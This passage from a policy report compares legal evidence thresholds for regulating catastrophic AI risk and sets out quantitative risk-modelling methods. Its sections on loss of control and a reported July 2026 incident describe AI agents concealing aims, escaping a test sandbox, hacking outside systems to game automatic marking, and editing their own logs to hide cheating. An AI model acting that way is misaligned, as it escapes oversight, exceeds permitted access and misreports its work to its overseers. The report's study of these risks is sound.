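*Blaise* is an imperfect precedent for general-purpose models, however. A pesticide needs approval before it can be sold, and the applicant must show that it is safe. The AI Act requires no such approval for a general-purpose model, so a gap in the evidence generally weakens the Commission's case. The *Bayer CropScience* litigation is a closer match because it concerned three insecticides that the Commission had approved and later restricted to protect bees. The General Court put the burden on the Commission to show that the conditions for approval were no longer met, but still upheld the restrictions in 2018. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

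All of these cases are about health or the environment, but EU courts treat the precautionary principle as a general one. A model that helps someone make a virus is easy to fit under it. It is unclear how the courts would treat loss of control, where the harm is harder to specify.

### Benzene and lead

U.S. law has no general precautionary principle, so the level of proof required depends on each statute's wording. Two old cases show how much difference the wording can make.

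In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but the agency had little evidence of harm at around 10 parts per million. It relied on a policy of assuming that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and therefore setting the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1980 the Supreme Court set the new limit aside in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, which lawyers call the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, read the statute as requiring the agency to find first that the workplace was unsafe, meaning that it posed a significant risk that a new limit could reduce. The agency had to show that such a risk was at least more likely than not.

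Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He did not set a threshold between these odds. He allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions when it interpreted the data, provided reputable scientific thought supported them, but he required it to find that the risk was significant rather than assume so.

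Four years earlier, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington had given a regulator much more latitude. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Manufacturers objected that it had not proved that lead from exhausts had harmed anyone. The court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that to endanger people is to put them at risk, which is less than harming them. Because the statute was precautionary and the evidence was at the frontier of science, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The agency could reason from trends, imperfect data and suspected relationships, but not from hunches or wild guesses.

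Wright also held that a smaller risk of a greater harm can endanger the public just as a greater risk of a smaller harm can. This reasoning is similar to the averaging in the worked example, where a 40 percent chance of a serious risk had a large effect on the result. In the Benzene case, by contrast, the agency had to establish that the risk was significant before it could regulate, and a large potential harm could not replace that finding.

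Neither statute covers AI models. But any AI statute will have its own threshold for regulation, and lawyers will argue about whether it resembles "endanger" or the Benzene case's "significant risk". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide what such words mean without deferring to the agency's reading, so a regulator who wants the easier threshold needs Congress to have written it into the statute.

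### A rule for unlikely catastrophes

American law used to have a rule for this kind of risk, where the harm is unlikely but would be disastrous. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1986 the White House Council on Environmental Quality required them to count a catastrophic impact as "reasonably foreseeable" even if its probability was low, provided that the analysis was "supported by credible scientific evidence", was "not based on pure conjecture", and stayed within the rule of reason. The rule replaced a requirement to analyse the worst case, which had invited speculation.

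The council repealed this rule in 2025, along with all its other regulations on environmental review. The repeal followed an executive order on energy, and the council's authority to issue binding rules had already been doubted in a court opinion, so the repeal was hardly a considered judgment about how to treat remote catastrophes. The statute still requires agencies to cover reasonably foreseeable effects, but they no longer have a common rule that puts low-probability disasters in that category.

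Even when it was in force, the rule required agencies only to analyse risks, not to forbid anything, and it would have been more likely to apply to a federal permit for a data centre's power plant than to the release of a model. Its wording is still useful to anyone drafting an AI law because it separates two questions that people tend to confuse: how likely a risk is, and whether credible evidence supports it. Under the rule, a risk needed credible evidence to be considered, but it did not need to be likely.

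### Catastrophic risk in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

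- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, other than from another such model.

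New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a different term, "critical harm", and a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These definitions set numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of an engineered pandemic is foreseeable in the sense that people have already considered it, but lawyers could argue either way about whether it is "material". This vagueness matters less than it would in a law that let regulators ban a product, because California's act mainly requires developers to publish how they assess and manage these risks and to report serious incidents. The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which can include unfounded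 reassurances, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

A claim with excellent evidence can still fail if the conduct it describes is not on the list. In the hospital claim, a gang uses GPT-6 Astra to lock the records of 50 hospitals. If the gang directs the attack closely, the claim falls outside the definition even if the deaths are certain, because the model acted with meaningful human oversight and California's clause on weapons does not mention cyber weapons. If the gang gives the model a list of hospitals and leaves it to work, the claim may fall inside the definition. A lawyer would also have to show that more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, and that the 50 break-ins were a single incident.

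### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has not enacted a threshold of its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how the government would come to block one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed published wording, though it dates from July. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, but it also covers help with a "cyber weapon" that is "not publicly available", which matters for the hospital claim. The bill does not define a cyber weapon, but software built to lock hospital records is a good candidate. The claim could therefore fail in California and pass under the federal bill on the same evidence. Lawyers should work from the bill itself, because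 the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, while the bill requires more than 50.

To issue an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce would need a written finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could be based on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

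The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. Because a catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm, a risk that a model poses today is imminent on a literal reading, even if the deaths would come in five years. A developer would answer that "imminent" must describe the harm, because otherwise the word would add nothing. The literal reading requires evidence of what the model can do now. The developer's reading also requires evidence that someone is about to use the model to cause harm, which a regulator will seldom have.

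This wording may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. The revision would let more protective state laws survive, whereas the July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. A lawyer may therefore have to meet both state and federal thresholds.

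The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and would require models to meet government safety standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors describes the Act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A court would apply the words of the statute rather than this politician's summary. If the final text did include "immediate", the power would be hard to use against a danger that builds slowly. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

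Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government has to establish a danger to use the emergency powers in the other two bills, but under a licensing scheme, missing evidence will usually count against the developer, much as it does for a pesticide company in Europe.

Anthropic has also proposed a threshold. CNA, drawing on Politico's reporting, says in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that the company's draft would let the government halt a model only for a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge first, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary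 acts and then defends the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. None of these proposals was law in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

### One claim under several rules

The table compares the main thresholds. The last column gives an interpretation of each rule, but no court has yet confirmed the interpretations of the newest rules.

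| Threshold | Text | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, definition of systemic risk (Article 3(65)) | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | A reasoned account of how the most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm; no past harm needed |
| AI Act, panel alert (Article 90) | "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | Facts about a particular model, with reasons |
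| AI Act, mitigation (Article 93) | "serious and substantiated concern" | Results of a formal evaluation that support the concern |
| EU precautionary cases (*Pfizer*, *Blaise*) | Not "purely hypothetical" | The best scientific data available, even if inconclusive |
| Benzene case (workplace safety) | "significant risk" | A finding, more likely than not, that the risk is significant |
| *Ethyl* (Clean Air Act, as it then stood) | "will endanger" | Reasoned inference from incomplete data |
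| Environmental review (repealed in 2025) | "credible scientific evidence", not "pure conjecture" | A credible analysis, even for a very unlikely disaster |
| SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 | "foreseeable and material risk" | A link from the model to listed conduct and a disaster above the size limit |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order (July 2026 bill) | "present or impending catastrophic risk" | A written finding that the Secretary can defend at a hearing |
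| SAFE AI Act, emergency power (sponsor's description) | "serious and immediate danger" | Depends on the final text; probably evidence that harm is close |

The pathogen claim is that a new model would help untrained people cause a deadly outbreak. Suppose the model is on sale in Europe and America, and the file contains two test results. In written tests, the model corrects mistakes in virus work more often than most virologists do. Outside testers also got past its safeguards in two days. Nobody has tested whether novices do better in a real laboratory when they use the model, and nobody knows of a group that is trying to cause an outbreak.

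The EU's scientific panel could send an alert based on this evidence, because it can identify a particular model, describe the harm and point to test results that give it reason to suspect a risk. The Commission could not yet demand stronger safeguards, because it has not done its own evaluation. If that evaluation produced the same results, the Commission would have a good argument that its concern was serious and substantiated, and *Pfizer* suggests that the lack of a laboratory trial would not defeat that argument.

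Under a statute like the one in the Benzene case, the claim fails. The agency would have to find that the risk is more likely than not significant, and it cannot show how well good answers on a written test predict success in a laboratory. Cautious assumptions could help it interpret a trial, but no trial has been done. A statute like the one in *Ethyl* would probably let the agency act, since the possible harm is enormous and the inference from the tests is reasonable.

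A laboratory trial comparing novices with and without the model could change several of these answers. If those with the model did much better, the agency might be able to meet the Benzene threshold, though it would still need evidence that someone might make the attempt. If they did no better, even the panel's alert would seem poorly supported. An agency under a Benzene-type statute should commission the trial before it drafts a rule, but the panel can send its alert without waiting for the result.

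## Tracing the path from a model to the harm

The two test results in the pathogen example cover the model's skill at virus work and the strength of its safeguards. They don't show how many groups would try to make a virus, whether a novice could finish the laboratory work, or how far an outbreak would spread. A prediction of a million deaths based on the test results alone omits those steps. A reassuring claim can omit them too, for example by treating one failed test as proof that no route to the harm exists.

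*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modelling as combining two tasks, laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The paper treats a capability score only as an input to this work, because the score contains no information about who will attack, whom they will target or what the damage will cost.

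The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" methods for modelling systemic risks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the code does not define those methods, and experts have not agreed on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A regulator should therefore expect risk models to vary widely in quality, and needs to know what goes into a good one.

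### Six steps from a scenario to a number

The most detailed public method comes from the research group SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted it from industries such as nuclear power and tried it on cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose a scenario. For cyberattacks, the team combined standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations. It then kept a few that had happened often, were realistic, or were likely to become worse with AI. A finished scenario is narrow. For example, a gang of about ten people breaks into small firms through flaws in their web applications, copies their data, locks the originals and demands a ransom. The team admits that this way of choosing favours attacks that resemble past ones.

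The second step is to break the scenario into quantities that someone could estimate. For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Their product is the expected loss per year. The modeller usually has to break the chance of success down further, into stages such as getting into the network and taking control of it. If the attacker needs every stage, the modeller multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent routes would be enough, and they have probabilities a and b of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If trying one route rules out the others, the modeller has to estimate which one the attacker would pick.

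It is hard to know how finely to divide the chain. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a list of specific routes will miss some that an expert's overall judgement would have allowed for. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate each stage, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen.

In the third step, the modeller estimates every quantity for a world without AI, using crime statistics, case histories and expert review. To check whether its reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but an agency could easily run the same test on its own experts.

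The fourth step is to pick measurable facts about AI systems that help estimate each quantity. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are cheap and allow comparisons between models. Trials that compare people working with and without AI measure more directly how AI changes what people can do, but they cost more, and their results go out of date when the next model appears.

The fifth step links benchmark scores to real-world quantities. Experts suppose that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a gang with that AI is to get through a given stage of the attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their estimates form a curve that relates test scores to real-world quantities. When a new model comes out, anyone can use its score to read an estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again.

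The sixth step carries the experts' uncertainty into the final estimate. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of possible losses supports statements such as "there is a 10 percent chance that annual losses will exceed $1 billion", which a regulator can compare with a legal limit. Aviation regulation already uses limits of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

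Numbers also make a claim easier to refute. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the damage stays flat, somebody has to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute because it is consistent with almost any result.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The table adds a best guess for the world with AI and two extreme cases. All the figures are invented.

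| | Attacks a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| With AI, best guess | 1,500 | 3% | $1 million | $45 million |
| With AI, both inputs low | 1,100 | 2% | $1 million | $22 million |
| With AI, both inputs high | 3,000 | 5% | $1 million | $150 million |

The best guess of the marginal risk (the part that AI adds) is $25 million. Blaming AI for the full $45 million would include $20 million of crime that would have happened anyway. The extra attacks alone would add $10 million, and so would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $5 million arises because the extra attacks also succeed more often.

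The total could be anywhere from $22 million to $150 million, so the marginal risk could be anywhere from $2 million to $130 million. A developer might quote the bottom of the range and a campaigner the top, but each figure is correct only if both inputs are at their limits at once. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two inputs vary independently, the average total is about $72 million, and 90 percent of the results fall between $34 million and $122 million. The average is well above the best guess of $45 million because the ranges extend further up than down, which an official couldn't tell from the best guess alone.

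The inputs may not be independent, though. If more attacks succeed, more criminals will probably want to try. If the two inputs rise and fall in step, the 90 percent range widens to about $26–$141 million. Murray and colleagues expect such a link but left it out of their own models to keep the computation manageable.

The constant loss of $1 million is the least realistic figure in the table. Most cyberattacks do modest damage but a few do enormous damage, so rare events can account for much of the average. The SaferAI method uses experts' estimates of the average and probably underestimates such risks, so the team recommends modelling the extreme cases separately.

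### Compared with what

The marginal risk of $25 million comes from comparing the new model with a world without AI. Suppose older models, which anyone can download, have already raised losses to $40 million. Compared with that, the new model adds only $5 million. Both figures are correct, and a developer will prefer the smaller one.

The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to delay this release, because a delay would not prevent the other $40 million. But it is a poor guide to AI's overall effect. Ten successive releases that each raise losses by 10 percent would multiply them by 2.6, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

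A statute can settle which comparison counts. Under California's SB 53, a developer can point to textbooks that contain much the same information, but not to another foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose model of any size), even if a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

Comparing attacks with and without AI is also getting harder. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, records of attacks without it will become scarce. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit people to do the task with and without AI, because there will be no reliable baseline to observe. An agency that wants a baseline from real attacks should collect the data soon.

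### What nine experts disagreed about

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine risk models for attacks ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to a state's theft of weapons designs. It takes the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It uses two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward.

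Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, the ransomware gang that attacks small firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, discussed the results with the others in an online workshop, and then gave a second set of estimates. The exercise took weeks or months of part-time work, which is why the team did it only once.

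The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the losses, than about the chance of getting through each stage. On the quantities, the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the difference is simply that a probability cannot go above 100 percent while a number of gangs has no ceiling. But the workshop notes also record real arguments:

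| Question | Why AI could matter a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| How many gangs would attack? | Newcomers could reuse old ransomware code without joining an established group | The main barrier is acceptance by a known group; one asked for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| How often would each gang attack? | AI could do the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws | More attacks would attract attention |
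| Could the gang spread through a firm's network? | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Would the victim pay? | AI could find more damaging files and write more persuasive demands | Company policy decides many payments, and skill at coding may not bring skill at negotiation |

Most of the doubts in the last column concern things that no hacking benchmark measures, so another test score would not settle them. Police records on how people join ransomware groups might settle them. The most useful thing such a study can show a regulator is probably which missing facts to look for.

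One expert's figure for the world with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability. An average would have hidden both mistakes, so anyone relying on a panel should ask for the individual estimates.

For the other eight models, the team replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security specialists. On the ransomware case, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the method multiplies the factors, these gaps compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also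 agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, even though it could by definition do everything the less capable one could.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' narrow ranges, which excluded the high values that had raised the baseline average. Stronger AI has been released since, and the study's estimates for an AI that could solve every benchmark task were higher still.

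These totals are unsuitable for a regulation, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers them, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

### How a chain can mislead

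Multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps looks rigorous, but people can abuse it to make a harm seem either more or less likely. Suppose a sceptic splits a claim into six steps, feels unsure about each, and gives them all 50 percent. The product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, which seems close to refuting the claim. At 80 percent each, the product is 26 percent, almost 17 times higher. For events that have never happened, few people could justify choosing 50 percent over 80 percent, so the conclusion depends on a difference that nobody can measure. It also depends on how many steps the sceptic chooses. Splitting every 80 percent step in two and giving each half 80 percent lowers the total from 26 percent to 7 percent without any change in the actual risk.

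Multiplying the chances of each step is valid only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. A gang that has already broken into a well-defended network is probably skilled, so its chances at the next step are better than average. If half of all gangs are skilled and pass each of the six steps 80 percent of the time, while the other half pass each step 20 percent of the time, the average chance at each step is 50 percent. Multiplying those averages gives a 1.6 percent chance of overall success, but 13 percent of attempts would succeed, about eight times as many.

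A second misuse is to treat one path as the only path. The 1.6 percent is the chance that one attempt along one path succeeds. With ten independent paths like it, each tried once, the chance that at least one works is about 15 percent. A thousand attempts a year along a single path would produce about 16 successes.

Alarming claims can also overstate risk by treating routes to harm as independent when they share a step. If five routes to a disaster are independent and each has a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67 percent. But if all five begin with the theft of the same model, and that theft has a 25 percent chance of happening, the total cannot exceed 25 percent, no matter how many more routes begin with the same theft. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by estimating a shared step once, before they combine the routes that depend on it.

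### When the AI is the actor

The takeover claim also consists of a chain of steps. An AI develops aims its makers did not intend, conceals them during testing, gets an opportunity to act, obtains computers outside its developer's control, resists shutdown, and causes human extinction. The SaferAI team believes its method could cover loss of control, which also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But so far the team has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

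Loss of control is harder to model. Police forces and security firms can roughly count ransomware gangs, but nobody has a comparable count of AI systems that would try to escape. The first steps of this chain depend on what a system tends to do when it has the chance, while benchmarks measure what it *can* do. A system that concealed its abilities would also distort those measurements, making every estimate based on them too low at once. Cyberattacks have an agreed catalogue of steps, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. They also point to the lack of historical cases, which makes it hard to tell whether a set of scenarios covers most of the danger or very little of it.

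The baseline for AI takeover is zero, because it cannot happen in a world without AI, so the whole risk is marginal. The chance of extinction from other causes gives a sense of scale, but it does not measure the risk AI adds. For a decision about a single model, a better baseline is a world in which its developer holds back and rivals carry on.

OpenAI's models have escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, which is direct evidence about some of the early steps in the chain. A regulator could model the path to a harm earlier in the chain than extinction, such as an AI that keeps running for a week on computers its developer cannot access. Such incidents could be frequent enough to count. The estimate would not depend on the most speculative steps at the end of the chain, though it would leave the extinction claim unresolved.

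### Writing the disaster first

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the more basic difficulty that nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of. They distinguish catastrophes that people have observed, catastrophes that people have only imagined, and catastrophes that nobody has imagined yet. They also warn against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

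Their remedy divides the work between two groups. The first, at an agency or similar body, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including its actors, decisions and circumstances. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely the story is and what it would cost, taking into account any real events in the meantime. The agency combines the estimates into a revised figure for that type of risk, publishes it with the story, and writes the next story. Each round adds a previously unimagined disaster to those already imagined.

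The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one request, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could work out which insured buildings and workers were in the path of the dust. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

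They argue that the process would restrain both complacency and overreaction. Its restraint on overreaction is easy to underrate. A story with five stages is easier to dispute than a vague fear, because a doubter can object to each stage. Keeping the two groups apart is also sensible, because people who have spent a month writing a disaster scenario may start to find it likely.

However, the Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of the job, because insurers mainly had to estimate losses, not how likely the bomb was. Each added detail also makes a story less probable. A bomb at that corner at that hour is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in the country, so a tiny probability for one story does not mean a tiny probability for the whole category. The agency would need many stories and some way of judging how much of the category they cover. Underwriters are independent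 of the authors, but they have no claims history for AI takeovers either.

### Problems that remain unsolved

The paper by Jackson and colleagues grew out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It lists open problems and is not meant to solve them.

Most current models assume that their inputs are independent of one another, usually without justification, even though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links between inputs is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Each link needs its own estimate, and those estimates can add more uncertainty than they remove.

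The risk models also describe a typical attack on a typical defence, but real attackers and defenders adjust to each other, sometimes within hours. Since any set of scenarios leaves some out, workshop participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk. Even if the risks from a developer's scenarios add up to less than the legal limit, the total risk may still exceed it.

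The hardest problem is checking the models' answers. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes these models describe, and are meant to help prevent, have not happened. Researchers can check individual links in the path to harm, for instance by comparing a predicted improvement in novices' performance with the result of a controlled trial. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. These checks can expose errors in a model but cannot prove it correct. Simulated experts raise a further concern, because the AI estimating the danger belongs to the same family of systems as the AI being assessed.

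Participants favoured building several models on different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of annual losses and still rank two safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be enough to decide where to spend money first. But setting or enforcing a legal limit may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, which an incomplete set of scenarios cannot provide.

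Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of likelihood with guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Engineers can give such guarantees for a reactor because they designed its parts and know how those parts work. Developers understand the inside of a large AI model far less well, so for now they can seldom give regulators such guarantees.

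## Weighing the evidence for each step

Once officials have traced the steps leading to a harm, they can note what supports each one: a real incident, a trial, a test score, an artificial experiment, an argument or an opinion. The list is not ranked by strength, since a sound argument can be stronger evidence than a badly run trial.

### Real incidents

An incident proves that something can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it will happen or how bad the next one will be. In the best-documented AI incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

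OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet despite controls meant to prevent it, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model did most of this. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) took part in the attack, and that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models, and that the intruder had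 reached several credentials and a small set of internal data.

The first accounts got the motive partly wrong. In July, reporters wrote that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In August, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so they could get it to accept those answers. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the marking didn't check how a model had reached its answer.

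Commentators read the incident in two ways. In Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, treats it as a sign of new capability and a warning about more powerful future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, blames poor engineering, because OpenAI had never truly sealed the environment. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* also described old methods and a very noisy attacker whose main strength was persistence. The attacker took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and most of them failed.

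By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the system that the models had first exploited and tightened access to it, but the models got back online the same day. Carelessness alone does not easily explain this. Other facts suggest that carelessness played a part. One OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet in late May, and the managers who dealt with a related fault in July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face's own tools also detected the attack but did not alert a person in time.

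Two experiments would help decide between the readings. In the first, testers could put older, public models in the same environment with the same amount of time and computing power. If those models also got out, the environment was the main problem. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that Tolmo's agents already get similar results without the latest models (*OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, carried by The Straits Times), but his remark can't replace test results. In the second, testers could put the July model in an environment that independent security engineers consider sound. If it still got out, capability would explain more of what happened.

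The two readings are compatible, and both are probably right. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that companies have run this kind of test for years and that the models are what changed. The breakout therefore happened in 2026 because of the models' capability, and nobody stopped it because of poor engineering. The choice of reading still affects policy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that a legal "kill switch" is designed for an overpowerful machine, whereas the incident showed a company that needed audits, security standards, liability rules and a duty to report. A regulator could adopt these measures without settling the dispute, since they would help on either reading.

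Neither reading covers what the models were inclined to do. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. Agents also altered records of their own actions to hide the cheating. This evidence supports two steps in the takeover claim, concealment and reaching computers outside the developer's control. It does not show that the models would resist shutdown or wanted to hurt anyone.

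Outsiders have checked only part of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI and covers events up to 13 July. Over the six days after that date, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. For that period, the public has to rely on accounts from OpenAI and the advisers it brought in.

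Regulators should ask of any incident how many similar ones went unreported. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure only when an incident risks a disaster above their size limits, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this one, according to Booth. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while". Anthropic has also found cases in its own hacking tests. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes them to failures of infrastructure and monitoring. The public count is therefore a minimum. To turn it into a rate, a regulator would also need the number of test runs that ended without trouble, which only the companies have.

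### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people who do a task with AI to people who do it without. If participants are assigned to the groups at random, other differences between the groups should roughly even out.

Three recent trials are especially informative. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the research organisation RAND ran a hacking trial for the UK's AI Security Institute.

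| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, June to August 2025 | Internet plus AI, or internet only | Finishing a core sequence of laboratory tasks within eight weeks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
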